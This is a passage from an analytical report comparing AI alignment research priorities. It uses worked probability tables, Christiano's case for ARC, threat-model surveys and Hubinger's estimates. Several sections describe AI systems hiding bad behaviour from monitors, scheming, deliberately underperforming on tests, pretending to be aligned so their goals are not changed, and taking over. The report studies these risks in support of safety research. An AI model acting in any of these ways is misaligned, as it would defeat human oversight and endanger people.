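### Large improvements can change it

The argument above treats the curve as a straight line, which is accurate only for small steps. Shah gave another reason to expect Ngo's P(doom) to be high, and this one concerns large steps. Ngo's strategy looked high-variance to Shah, and people usually justify such strategies by a high P(doom). They talk of "playing to your outs", a phrase from card games that means playing as if the few cards that could save a losing game will come, because nothing else can win.

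A choice between two hypothetical agendas, with numbers invented for this report, shows when this makes sense. One agenda is certain to add 0.5 to the log-odds of success. The other has a 10% chance of adding 5 and otherwise adds nothing. Both add 0.5 on average.

| P(doom) | Gain in S from the sure agenda | Expected gain in S from the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.8 points | 2.0 points |
| 50% | 12.2 points | 4.9 points |
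| 84% | 7.9 points | 8.1 points |
| 99% | 0.6 points | 5.9 points |

At 50% doom, the sure agenda raises the chance of success from 50% to 62.2%, a gain of 12.2 points. The gamble raises it to 99.3% if it succeeds, but it succeeds only one time in ten, so its expected gain is about 4.9 points. At 99% doom, the sure agenda raises the chance from 1% to 1.6%, while a successful gamble raises it to 60%. The gamble has the higher expected gain when P(doom) is above about 84%.

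The sure agenda is worth more at moderate risk because most of the gamble's gain has little effect. Once avoiding doom is nearly certain, adding more to the log-odds barely changes the probability. When the risk is low, the sure agenda removes about 39% of it, while the gamble, which has a 10% chance of working, can never remove more than 10% on average. At very high risk there is plenty of room to improve, but the sure agenda is too small to change the probability much. If both agendas were a hundred times smaller, their values would stay within about 3% of each other at every level of P(doom).

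The flip point also depends on the ambitious agenda's estimated chance of success. If that estimate were 20% instead of 10%, the order would flip at a risk of about 62%. Two people who both estimate the risk at 70% could then disagree about which agenda to fund because one gives the ambitious agenda a 10% chance of success and the other gives it 20%.

This example supports part of what Shah said, namely that a high P(doom) can be a good reason to prefer ambitious research that is unlikely to succeed. Inferring a high P(doom) from a person's ambitious research is less secure, because the example assumes that both agendas act on the same curve. An ambitious agenda might be useful in situations where the sure one would not work at all.

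### Comparing agendas by the situations in which they pay off

Instead of one overall probability, we can list the different situations we might be in and ask what a line of research would do in each of them. For each situation, the value is

probability of the situation × chance that the research succeeds in it × effect on the risk there

and the total value is the sum over all the situations. The effect should include only the reduction that would not have happened without the research. A comment on *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* makes the same point about problems that may have no solution. If there is a probability p that a problem is soluble, working on it is worth p times what it would be worth if we were sure.

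John Wentworth used a version of this reasoning in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). In most technical fields, people try a design, see what goes wrong, and improve it. Wentworth argued that we will probably survive if this process works for alignment, because people can usually fix the problems they can see, so if AI kills us, it will probably be because the process failed. He concluded that people who want to reduce the risk should generally focus on cases where iteration fails.

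His argument identifies where most of the risk is, but the value of research also depends on how likely it is to succeed there. Suppose 80% of the risk comes from situations where iteration fails, and 20% from situations where it works but people don't do enough of it. If a project aimed at the 20% is ten times as likely to succeed as one aimed at the 80%, and each would remove the same share of the risk it targets, the first is worth two and a half times as much. Some of Wentworth's critics made the related objection that technical progress usually comes from iteration, so we should expect other approaches to be less effective. They also rejected the sharp division between situations where iteration works and those where it fails, since researchers can sometimes restate a problem in a form that lets them test solutions.

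### Christiano's return to the Alignment Research Center

In August 2026 Christiano announced that he was returning to lead the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where he had earlier done theoretical alignment research. He explained his reasons in *Returning to ARC* (2026), with numbers that make them unusually easy to follow.

ARC wants to find mechanistic explanations of neural networks, which would let people predict what a network does by analysing how it works, without running it. Christiano gives the example of a program that plays chess. At present, researchers find out how often it beats a particular opponent by having the two play many games. With a good explanation, they could calculate the answer with less computation than playing the games takes. If the program had learned to lose on purpose in some positions, the calculated chance of winning would be lower there, even if the explanation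 included nothing about what the program was trying to do. ARC hopes to estimate the chance of dangerous behaviour in the same way, and then to train models to reduce it.

The plan depends on two assumptions. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour, which he thinks is less likely than not. If the second holds, an automated search could find explanations for networks that people could never analyse by hand.

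According to *Returning to ARC*, most current alignment research tries to influence what models learn from training, stop them from doing harm, or detect misalignment. Christiano thinks this is great work and that many people should do it, but he estimates a 20–30% chance that existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, meaning that people can't use them to get competitive work out of an AI system without the system taking over.

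He also expects the methods to fail together. No matter how developers adjust the details of training, very capable models may learn to do whatever it rewards, including hiding bad behaviour. Monitoring stops working when people can't recognise harmful behaviour even after someone points it out. Researchers who detect misalignment still need a way to fix it. If models reach this stage, more work on the same methods won't help much beyond giving researchers more time.

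Christiano therefore asks what people would do with the time. He thinks they would probably gain months or years, with less than a 50% chance of even a four-year delay. He expects that time to be chaotic, with too few people to deal with all the immediate threats. AI systems might help with research, but their conceptual work might still be poor, and people might not be able to check it quickly. He would like somebody to have an alternative under way before then, and he thinks ARC's is the most promising.

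### Overall risk and the chance that existing methods fail

Christiano's 20–30% is close to his estimate of the overall risk of AI takeover, but he says in *Returning to ARC* that this is partly a coincidence. A takeover could happen even if people had methods that would have worked, because they failed to apply them well enough. Existing methods could also break down without causing a takeover, if researchers find an alternative or countries agree not to build systems they can't control.

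The two probabilities are related as follows:

P(takeover) = P(break down) × P(takeover if they break down) + P(no breakdown) × P(takeover if they don't)

Three hypothetical researchers who all estimate the overall risk at 20% can hold very different views.

| | Chance that existing methods break down | Risk if they do | Risk if they don't | Overall risk | Share of the risk that comes from breakdown |
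|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher A | 25% | 50% | 10% | 20% | 63% |
| Researcher B | 25% | 32% | 16% | 20% | 40% |
| Researcher C | 60% | 30% | 5% | 20% | 90% |

Researcher C expects current methods to break down but also expects people to respond well. Researcher B worries more that developers will use adequate methods carelessly. All three researchers would give the same P(doom), but C has the most reason to support a new approach, and B has the most reason to improve the existing ones.

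A reader of *Returning to ARC* asked Christiano how two of his estimates fit together. Christiano had called it fairly likely that existing methods could work in principle but that AI would take over anyway because of poor implementation, yet he put the overall risk at only 20–30%. He replied that he had meant to say that the other 70–80% of cases would not be easy, and added that they carry enough risk that a technical person should, by default, try to reduce it. He considers this one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC.

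### From a 10% chance to a 0.4-point reduction

Christiano estimates that ARC has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He thinks success would reduce the risk of takeover by a lot, and that doing the work now makes success significantly more likely. Including some smaller benefits, he expects ARC's work over the next few years to cut the risk by about a fiftieth, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

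*Returning to ARC* doesn't give the steps between these figures, but we can check what they require. Suppose the whole benefit comes from cases where existing methods break down. If we take 25% as the probability of this and assume that ARC's chance of success is 10% there too, then

0.25 × 0.10 × effect = 0.4 percentage points

If existing methods break down, ARC's success would have to lower the risk by 16 percentage points. For researcher A, who puts the risk in that case at 50%, this means lowering it to 34%. The required reduction is smaller if the research also helps in the other cases. It may well do so, because a better way to predict a model's behaviour would be useful even if existing methods can scale.

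The 0.4-point reduction that Christiano claims is also modest, at a fifth of the most that a 10% chance of success could achieve. If success removed all of the risk and nobody else could have done the same, the expected reduction would be a tenth of 20 points, or 2 points.

Christiano compares ARC with other projects of similar size. By that standard, a reduction of 0.4 points may be enough to justify a career, because very few people can expect to change the probability of a global catastrophe by even that much. If fifty projects each cut the remaining risk by a fiftieth, they would together reduce it from 20% to about 7%. He also thinks that if ARC fails, there is a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months, so the researchers may avoid spending many years on a mistake.

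### Why a moderate estimate can support an ambitious bet

The earlier gamble did much worse than the sure agenda at 20% doom, yet Christiano chooses a gamble at about that level of risk. One reason is that no single project offers a sure gain as large as 0.5 in log-odds. Going from 20% to 19.6% is equivalent to a sure gain of about 0.025, a twentieth of 0.5. ARC only has to beat what the same people could achieve elsewhere.

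The other reason is that the two kinds of work are useful in different situations. If existing methods break down, even a large improvement to them might achieve very little, while a new approach could remove much of the risk. Someone who gives this situation only a one-in-four chance can still think it worth preparing for, especially when most of the field is preparing for something else.

The same reasoning can favour incremental work. A project with an even chance of lowering the risk by one point in the 75% of cases where existing methods can scale would be worth 0.75 × 0.5 × 1, or about 0.38 points, almost the same as ARC. If its chance of success were 70%, it would be worth about 0.53 points, more than ARC. Christiano's estimates of the overall risk and of a 20–30% chance that existing methods break down are compatible with either choice.

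Christiano's case is consistent with Shah's argument that people who think engineering is nearly useless will tend to have a high P(doom), because Christiano doesn't think it is useless. In a footnote to *Returning to ARC*, Christiano writes that building scientific understanding should be the large majority of alignment work, with "a bit of effort" for the most promising fundamentally new methods. But his case does show that a respected researcher's choice of an ambitious theoretical project is poor evidence that he expects disaster.

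### Which inputs a critic would dispute

A critic could accept Christiano's overall risk estimate and still reject his conclusion. The table below shows the calculation with a 16-point effect, changing one input at a time.

| What the critic believes | Changed input | Expected reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 25%, 10% and 16 points | 0.40 points |
| Existing methods will probably be enough | Chance of breakdown is 5% | 0.08 points |
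| Existing methods will almost certainly fail | Chance of breakdown is 80% | 1.28 points |
| ARC's goals are close to impossible | Chance of success is 1% | 0.04 points |
| Others would find a solution in time anyway | Effect is 4 points | 0.10 points |

One commenter on *Returning to ARC* thought Christiano was much too optimistic about existing methods. The commenter argued that most of what people call alignment work just adds more reinforcement learning (training by reward) on examples loosely connected with good behaviour. The commenter thought no current technique had a chance of scaling to superintelligence, and pointed out that companies had taken weeks to notice their own models hacking outside firms. Christiano replied that he counts adjustments to reinforcement learning among existing methods. He also thinks developers could push these methods much harder, so their poor performance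 today doesn't show their limits. The commenter's criticism makes ARC's work look more valuable if the commenter also accepts the 10%.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, said in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that basic methods of scalable oversight had worked better than he expected, though he added a caveat about the effort that had gone into this work. Good results on current models should make us somewhat less worried that existing methods will fail. But Christiano's 20–30% estimate is about a point that no system has reached, and he says nobody has any idea when the breakdown would come.

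The 10% is probably the easiest input to dispute. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, reported in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) that researchers there usually gave the ambitious plan a 10–20% chance of succeeding. His own estimate was about 0%. He compared the work to building a bridge across the Atlantic, with some of the team laying bricks in Liverpool while others planned the road in New York.

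Matolcsi worried mainly that some of a model's behavior has no explanation inside the model. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" only because the two words appear together in its training data. ARC's method would have to leave facts like this unexplained without also leaving "the model behaves well in tests" unexplained. It would also have to avoid wasting compute on explaining things the model itself doesn't understand. He knew of no good plan for either problem.

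Christiano answered in 2026, after his return, in a comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. He said ARC now expects to explain everything in a purely computational system, and to accept unexplained facts only when they concern data from the outside world. For example, it should be possible to calculate how much less often a chess program wins after losing its queen. ARC has also dropped its plan to divide a limited budget among things to explain, and now wants a single explanation, roughly as large as the network itself, that would help answer typical questions about the network. Christiano admitted that these changes make the plan look more ambitious, but he thinks they concentrate the difficulty in its early steps, where failure would show sooner.

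The results so far don't settle the matter. According to a post on ARC's website, the organisation made its fastest conceptual and theoretical progress since at least 2022 in 2025, but this is an insider's judgement. Christiano wrote under his announcement that ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest networks, which is consistent with both his 10% estimate and a figure much closer to zero.

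Matolcsi explained his estimate by saying he was nervous that 0% might sound overconfident, but he thought that if he raised it merely out of caution, the stakes would oblige him to work at ARC. He compared this to Pascal's mugging, in which someone gives in to a very unlikely promise because the promised reward is so large. The calculation does have this weakness, because a big enough effect makes even a 1% chance look attractive, and nobody can reliably tell 1% from 0.1% for a plan that no one has tried.

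Other readers questioned how much success would help. One argued that whether a system is aligned depends on what people want from it and on the circumstances, and that no explanation of the network's computation can provide this information. Christiano expects to start with precisely defined questions, such as how likely an investigation is to find something badly wrong. He said his ideas for harder cases were "far from a complete story". Another reader pointed out that a compact explanation of how a network performs a task might also help people build more efficient networks. If this speeds up the arrival of dangerous systems, success would help less than Christiano thinks and could even do harm.

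## The view that threat models come first

On the view that threat models come first, alignment researchers prioritize different work because they expect different things to go wrong. Christiano's case for ARC, for example, is about one kind of catastrophe, a takeover by AI systems. Someone who worries more that people will use AI to build weapons could accept all his numbers and still work on something else. Researchers may not notice that they expect different threats for a long time, since they use the word "alignment" for several different aims.

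### Three meanings of alignment

Anyone who talks about aligning AI has to say what they want to align and with what. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) distinguish three common sets of answers in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*.

| Concept | What researchers want to align | What they want to align it with |
|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | Behaviour that they can measure on particular tasks | The developers' intentions |
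| Social judiciousness | AI systems as people actually use them | An outside standard, such as fairness or truthfulness |
| Takeover avoidance | Whatever a very capable AI system is trying to bring about | Goals that don't lead to a takeover |

Researchers who work on task reliability, for instance, train language models to follow instructions or to make up fewer facts. Those who work on social judiciousness study AI's effects on society, such as biased facial recognition and the spread of misinformation. A recommender system that maximises clicks may do exactly what its designers intended and still leave its users addicted or politically polarised. Those who work on takeover avoidance fear that a very capable AI will pursue a goal nobody intended and hide it until people can no longer interfere.

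LaCroix (2026) gives alignment another meaning in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, treating it as a question of governance. LaCroix asks whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what is given up to achieve this, which researchers can't answer by studying the model alone.

### Work that serves one aim and harms another

Jha and colleagues sort threat models by the source of the danger so that people know where to intervene. Some harms come from incompetence, as when a predictive policing tool repeats the biases in its training data. Others, including all takeovers, come from competence directed at the wrong thing.

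Jha and colleagues' main example is hallucination, a language model's tendency to state falsehoods confidently. Someone worried about misinformation wants less of it, but someone worried about AI takeover may object to work that reduces it because that work makes models more competent. A model with a more accurate picture of its situation might be better at scheming against the people who oversee it, or at doing badly on a test on purpose. On this view, reducing hallucinations may be undesirable without specific countermeasures. They also mention training a model so that its written reasoning never looks objectionable, which users may like but which may teach the model to hide its intentions.

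Jha and colleagues argue for the hallucination example but don't test it. They leave it to future experiments to measure how much reducing hallucinations improves the abilities a scheming model would need, and if that effect is tiny, so is the conflict between the two aims. They accept that some work serves several aims at once, such as filtering dangerous or biased material out of training data. They claim that the aims compete in at least some cases, which is a weaker claim than that they usually do.

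People who share a threat model can still disagree about what to work on. Some researchers fear gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence as AI takes over more of what they do. One response is to give chatbots better access to facts so that they are less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to agree with whatever users say. But someone with the same fear might think that letting a company's model override its users' beliefs concentrates power, and prefer models that don't judge those beliefs. Jha and colleagues point out that the better-informed model might also be more aware of its own situation, which is bad for avoiding an AI takeover, while the non-judgmental model might fail to correct deluded users.

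### Methods and values

The conference abstract of *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* attributes the tension to threat models and to differences in method and values. The full paper describes the difference in method as a disagreement about speculation. People working on takeover avoidance have to reason about future systems, which some researchers on social harms see as a distraction from concrete harms. Jha and colleagues think this probably explains part of the disagreement about takeover. They add that predicting a system's effects on society also requires speculation, so the difference is one of degree.

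Proponents of this view deny that the disagreement is purely about values. They argue that almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so researchers who put other aims first must find one implausible, which is a disagreement about facts. But a researcher could find takeover plausible and still work on bias, either because they expect to achieve more there or because they prioritize people AI already harms.

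Values can also divide people who agree that takeover is the main danger. *The Problem With the Word 'Alignment'* (Grietzer and Jha, 2024) lists several problems that are all called "alignment". In the comments, one of the two writers called the list a rough attempt to separate "research tastes" and noted that someone could try to prevent a takeover while accepting AI systems that keep people happy but leave them no autonomy.

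### What Jha and colleagues recommend

They want researchers to separate broad policy goals, such as preventing gradual disempowerment, from the model properties they study. They also want researchers to acknowledge differences in method openly. Authors would say what they are aligning and by what standard, and conferences would choose reviewers to match. In support, they cite a 2025 analysis which found that researchers on AI ethics and on AI safety mostly cite their own side. They acknowledge that this is evidence of separate communities and can't show that the aims conflict.

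Another recommendation is to use narrower terms. An experiment on a current chatbot's apparent preferences could be described as a study of "preference alignment", which leaves readers free to debate whether the results are relevant to takeover. Researchers on social harms should likewise say whether a harm comes from bad training data or from malicious use of a working system. More varied training data might make a facial recognition tool more accurate on darker-skinned people, but it won't help those who object to the police using the tool at all.

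Finally, researchers should explain these differences to policymakers. The EU's AI Act refers to alignment with human intent and calls for appropriate evaluation methods, but it doesn't distinguish the three aims. An auditor who tests a model for demographic bias won't learn whether it can copy itself to other computers. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind similarly thinks that "really smart people" are talking past each other about present and future dangers, and that it helps to spell out the technical paths that lead to harm.

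### Which catastrophe researchers expected in 2020

Even among people who worry about existential catastrophe, there is no single threat model. In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 answered. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to estimate the probability of each of these scenarios:

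- A single hostile AI system quickly becomes capable of dominating the world.
- Developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence, and people lose control once the systems are capable enough.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the ones people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence.
- Developments in AI make a war between humans worse, and the war causes the catastrophe.
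- Somebody deliberately misuses AI.

The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios, and 20% for "other scenarios". (Medians for separate questions needn't add up to 100%.) But individual answers differed widely. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more, and 64% of respondents gave at least three scenarios 10% or less. For the scenario with a single hostile system, the middle half of answers ranged from 5% to 20%. Respondents also reported low confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

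Respondents to the survey had to assume that a catastrophe had happened, so someone with a P(doom) of 1% and someone with a P(doom) of 90% could give the same answers. Their answers varied a great deal, which shows that people working on the same general problem had different threat models, not simply different estimates of the overall risk. However, the published summary doesn't connect the scenarios to what the respondents worked on or wanted others to fund, so we can't tell from it whether people who feared war, for instance, favoured different research from people who feared a hostile superintelligence.

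The answers are also old, and by 2020, 69% of the respondents had already lowered their probability for the single hostile system since their first year in the field. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked a broader group of 272 experts about 24 separate risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments carry on as they are. The threshold for a catastrophe was much lower than for an existential one, for example more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. We can't compare these results directly with the 2020 ones, but both groups of respondents spread the danger over many sources.

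One category in Saeri and colleagues' survey shows how difficult it is to get a threat model from survey answers. The experts put the chance of catastrophe from AI with dangerous capabilities at 21.5%. That category includes harm by malicious people, by misaligned systems and through accidental failure, so two experts who both answered 21.5% might want different safeguards.

### The same P(doom) with different priorities

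Suppose two researchers both have a P(doom) of 20%. One attributes 15 points of it to takeover by misaligned AI and 5 to deliberate misuse, and the other reverses these figures. They are choosing between a project against takeover and one against misuse. The table gives the reduction in overall risk that each researcher should expect, in percentage points, under two assumptions about how well the projects work.

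| | Each project removes a tenth of its target risk | | Takeover project removes a fifth, misuse project a twentieth | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| | Takeover project | Misuse project | Takeover project | Misuse project |
| Researcher who mainly fears takeover | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.25 |
| Researcher who mainly fears misuse | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 |

If the projects are equally effective, the two researchers should choose differently, and discussing their P(doom) would not reveal why. But if the takeover project is four times as effective against its target, both should choose it, even though one of them thinks misuse is three times as likely to cause the catastrophe. People's threat models determine which project they should choose only when they think the available research is about equally promising, and that judgement depends partly on which methods they trust.

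### Olah's scale of difficulty

Researchers who agree that misaligned AI is the main threat can still disagree about how hard it is to prevent. Chris Olah of Anthropic drew a scale of alignment difficulty with five labels: trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P vs. NP, and impossible. P vs. NP is an unsolved question in computer science, roughly whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve.

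The scale develops an idea in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which describes what the company would do depending on how hard it is to make AI safe. If existing techniques are largely enough, the main dangers are misuse and social disruption, and Anthropic might turn to helping policymakers. If the problem is somewhat harder, it expects to make progress by improving techniques such as Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow written principles. If the problem is harder still, mechanistic interpretability seems the most promising approach. If it is unsolvable, the company's job is to collect evidence of this and persuade the world not to build dangerous AI.

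*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) tries to put numbers on Olah's labels, using rough estimates of the work that went into each.

| Problem | Person-years of work | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Steam engine safety | 15,000–30,000 | about 200 years |
| Rocketry, to the end of the Apollo programme | 3.3–3.7 million | 69 years |
| P vs. NP, so far | 3,000–6,000 | 55 years |
| AI safety, so far | 3,600–27,000 | 25 years |

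The post suggests that alignment is perhaps 10–20% done. If the work so far amounts to 10,000 person-years, the total would be 50,000 to 100,000, which is more than steam engine safety took but far less than Apollo. The estimates come from AI chatbots, and two of the chatbots gave ranges for AI safety that didn't overlap, so even the order of magnitude is uncertain.

The table also shows that Olah's scale measures more than effort. Mathematicians have spent far less time on P vs. NP than engineers spent on rockets, but few people can do the work, and hiring thousands more wouldn't help much. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* explains that, beyond Apollo, the scale measures how far a solution depends on a new way of thinking that money can't readily buy.

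This is why a person's position on the scale is relevant to their priorities. Someone who puts alignment near Apollo, which cost about $200 billion in today's money, has reason to want a huge expansion of the field. Someone who puts it near P vs. NP probably thinks that most current work won't carry over to superintelligence, and that the missing insight is in an abstract area where very few people work. They have reason to support agent foundations, or a pause in AI development until someone finds the missing insight.

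### Difficulty and P(doom)

How hard a person thinks alignment is may be a better predictor of the research they favour than their P(doom). Someone who thinks alignment is as hard as P vs. NP, but is confident that governments will stop AI development in time, would have a low P(doom) and still see little reason to fund incremental work. Someone whose P(doom) is high only because they expect developers to skip fairly easy work would want better safety standards and would not need a new theory of intelligence.

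*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* also separates difficulty from risk. It gives a 10% chance of extinction from misaligned AI even if alignment is easy and current techniques carry over to superintelligence. Its example is Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot, who built the first steam-powered vehicle in 1769 without brakes, which earlier steam pumps hadn't needed, and allegedly drove it into a wall. With a superintelligent AI, there might be no chance to correct such an oversight. Some commenters replied that having to solve a problem on the first try makes it harder than the steam engine. The disagreement was partly about what Olah's label means, so two people who both choose "steam engine" may hold different views.

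*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* asserts that difficulty explains a large part of the variation in P(doom) among experts, but offers no survey to support this. It's also hard to learn from current models how difficult alignment is. Jan Leike told Transformer that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because the models aren't really superhuman yet. Anthropic warned in 2023 that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. The company responded by spreading its research over a range of scenarios, so its choice of projects reflects its uncertainty about difficulty more than any single estimate.

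### Where a threat model belongs

In one sense, threat models are part of a risk estimate. P(doom) is the sum of the probabilities of all the ways doom could happen, counting each outcome once. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, gives some of these probabilities in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). In early 2024 he saw a 5–10% chance of a catastrophic problem caused by a model becoming misaligned while it learns to predict text, and he has since lowered this to 1–5%. His 2024 figure was 10–15% for later training that accidentally brings out a misaligned character.

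Hubinger's highest figure, 20–25%, was for training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business. These tasks reward a model for gathering resources and influence, and enough of this training may produce an agent with long-term goals of its own. Such an agent has a reason to pretend to be aligned, so that developers don't change its goals. If its behaviour looks good, training that rewards good results won't correct the goals behind it. He still considers this the most worrying threat.

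Lowering one of these probabilities lowers P(doom) if the others stay the same, but Hubinger's priorities depend on how the risk divides among the threats. He next wants researchers to investigate training on long tasks using model organisms, which are models deliberately made misaligned for study. Field's survey suggests that the size of the estimate and the threat model are related in practice. Experts who thought future AI would be a tool without its own goals also tended to think people overstate catastrophic risks.

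A threat model can also depend on a person's method. Hubinger says we have yet to meaningfully encounter the danger from long tasks, which he and his co-authors first argued was a threat in 2019. A researcher who accepts only failures in existing systems as evidence would exclude it from their threat model. Yet Hubinger wants to study it by experiment, so identifying a threat by argument doesn't commit a researcher to theoretical work. He favours interpretability because he thinks more capable models will get better at acting aligned in tests, but not necessarily at keeping misaligned thoughts out of their internal workings. This reason is about which method will keep working, and it applies to more than one of the threats he describes.

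It therefore makes sense to treat threat models as a separate factor, though they overlap with the other two. They seem to matter most for broad choices, such as whether to work on misuse, bias or takeover. They explain much less of the dispute between Ngo and Shah, who both have misaligned AI in mind.

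## The view that habits of mind and institutions shape both

The dispute between Ngo and Shah may stem from something that shapes both risk estimates and methods, such as a researcher's habits of reasoning or workplace. If so, persuading a researcher to change their estimate might not change the research they favour.

### Trust in abstract argument

Anyone who estimates the risk from superintelligent AI has to decide how much weight to give abstract arguments when there is little direct evidence. Some people call reluctance to draw strong conclusions from such arguments "conservative epistemology".

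Being cautious about making claims is different from being cautious in practice. Yudkowsky explained the difference in 2001 with the example of a toll bridge. To forecast its revenue cautiously, we assume that half as many people as expected will drive across, but to design it cautiously, we assume ten times as many as expected, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. A researcher who declines to predict catastrophe because the evidence is thin is cautious in the first way, but not in the second.

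Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, draws a similar contrast in *More Is Different for AI* between an engineering approach to risk, which starts from existing systems, and a philosophy approach, which relies more on thought experiments about future ones. Steinhardt is describing ways of predicting problems, whereas Ngo's "engineering-type" describes research. In a comment on *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, Steinhardt answered a critic who had pointed out that all his evidence for sudden changes in AI came from the engineering side. He replied that each approach has its own strengths and limitations, and that the default in machine learning is to rely on about 95% empiricism and 5% philosophy when making predictions, while he would prefer something closer to half and half. These percentages express his judgement about how to reason, not a measured record of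 success.

There are good reasons for either attitude. Most people would lose an argument about global warming to a clever enough conspiracy theorist, and they would still be right not to change their minds. Pessimistic theories about AI are also hard to test if their supporters can explain any well-behaved model by saying it is too weak to be dangerous or is hiding its goals. But waiting for direct evidence is safe only if the evidence arrives before the catastrophe.

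A person's attitude to abstract argument may affect what their P(doom) means. Someone who habitually ignores possibilities that lack direct evidence might write 10% on a survey but never think of extinction as a real possibility when choosing what to work on.

### How one attitude could produce both

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two researchers initially put the risk of an AI takeover at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. They consider the same two pieces of evidence, but one trusts abstract arguments and the other is wary of them. Each multiplies the odds by how much more likely the evidence would be if a takeover were coming than if it weren't.

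| | Trusting researcher | Wary researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Initial estimate | 5% | 5% |
| Weight given to a theoretical argument for takeover | × 10 | × 1.5 |
| Estimate after the argument | 34% | 7% |
| Weight given to good behaviour by current models | × 1 | × 1/3 |
| Final estimate | 34% | 3% |

The trusting researcher thinks the argument would be much less convincing if there were no danger. The wary researcher thinks people can construct a convincing argument for almost anything, so hearing one barely changes their view. Both see that current models mostly behave well. The wary researcher finds this reassuring, while the trusting researcher points out that a model with hidden goals would behave well too.

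When choosing what to work on, the trusting researcher prefers theory to experiments because they expect to learn about future systems by reasoning and have already decided that the behaviour of current models reveals little. The wary researcher prefers experiments. Neither bases this choice on their risk estimate, but in a field full of people like them, high estimates would be correlated with theoretical work. If a frightening experiment then raised the wary researcher's estimate to 34%, they would probably want more experiments.

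However, trust in abstract argument doesn't always raise P(doom), because there are also abstract arguments that AI will be safe. Someone who prefers theory might have a low estimate because they are persuaded that commercial pressure will make companies build well-behaved products. Some people also do theory for reasons unrelated to risk. One early contributor to agent foundations says he sees little connection between the field and the AI systems companies are developing now, and works on it because he loves it.

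Two people who trust arguments equally could still disagree because they start from different estimates of the risk. Those who see AI as one more technology expect pessimists to prove their case, because people have usually made technologies safe by trial and error. Those who see it as the creation of something more powerful than humanity, with goals that may differ from ours, expect the developers to show that it is safe.

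### Wentworth's critique

Institutions may also affect which research survives. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024), Wentworth compared the field to a drunk man who loses his keys in a park but searches under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth thinks most researchers work on easy problems instead of those that might decide whether humanity survives. He mostly assumes this and tries to explain how it happened.

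His main explanation is selection. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows even when people can't check. She correctly realises that she is getting nowhere and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge an answer. He produces small but tangible results, feels that he is making progress and continues to get funding. Funders can easily see that Bob has results, but can't easily measure whether his results make humanity safer. If this happens often enough, most of the field will end up working on easy problems.

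This account doesn't require anyone to be dishonest, and Wentworth accepts that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. Selection could also link risk estimates to research methods. Suppose there are 200 newcomers, half with high risk estimates and half with low ones, and in each half 50 people choose difficult theory and 50 choose experiments. The experiments produce results, so 40 of the 50 experimenters in each half stay. Theory seldom produces results, so mostly the more worried people persist, say 20 of the 50 with high estimates and 5 of the 50 with low ones. Now 80% of the remaining theorists have high estimates, compared with half of the remaining experimenters, even though nobody has changed their mind and nobody's estimate affected their initial choice.

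Wentworth thinks companies select ideas in a similar way. He describes a hypothetical chief executive who wants to win the race to AGI and meets two safety experts. One thinks alignment is so hard that racing makes no sense. The other's views, interpreted loosely, could justify racing, so the executive adopts them as company policy. The outcome is the same whether the executive is cynical or just bad at noticing rationalisations.

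Wentworth also describes "flinching away". In his example, a researcher called Carol is studying how to learn what an AI knows when it could tamper with its sensors. She briefly wonders whether she could solve the problem without relying on the sensors, sees no way to begin, and turns back to something easier. She then finds a reason for doing so, for instance that her work will help with near-term AI systems, which might solve the harder problem later. Wentworth says that if someone talks her out of this reason, she will soon find another.

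This part of his critique is hard to test, since a researcher with several good reasons for working on an easier problem would behave the same way. Wentworth admits that he is speculating about other people's thinking and that they will find his speculation unfair.

He proposes recruiting physicists and having them form a mostly separate community. He says that most recruits in recent years came through university clubs associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. In his view, most of these students lack the technical background to see how to approach the hardest problems, which requires roughly the skills of a postdoctoral physicist. If he is right about training, two people with the same risk estimate could choose different work because only one of them can see how to start on a hard problem.

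An organiser of a theory conference that Wentworth praised called his blanket dismissal of other work silly. The organiser thinks that theory is neglected but may arrive too late, and that a sound theory of deep learning will need a lot of ordinary experimental work. Another researcher who shares some of Wentworth's doubts pointed out that people easily deceive themselves with beautiful ideas, and that using an idea is a way to test it. Tangible results can tempt researchers away from important problems, as Wentworth fears, but can also reveal their mistakes.

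### Ngo's account of the past decade

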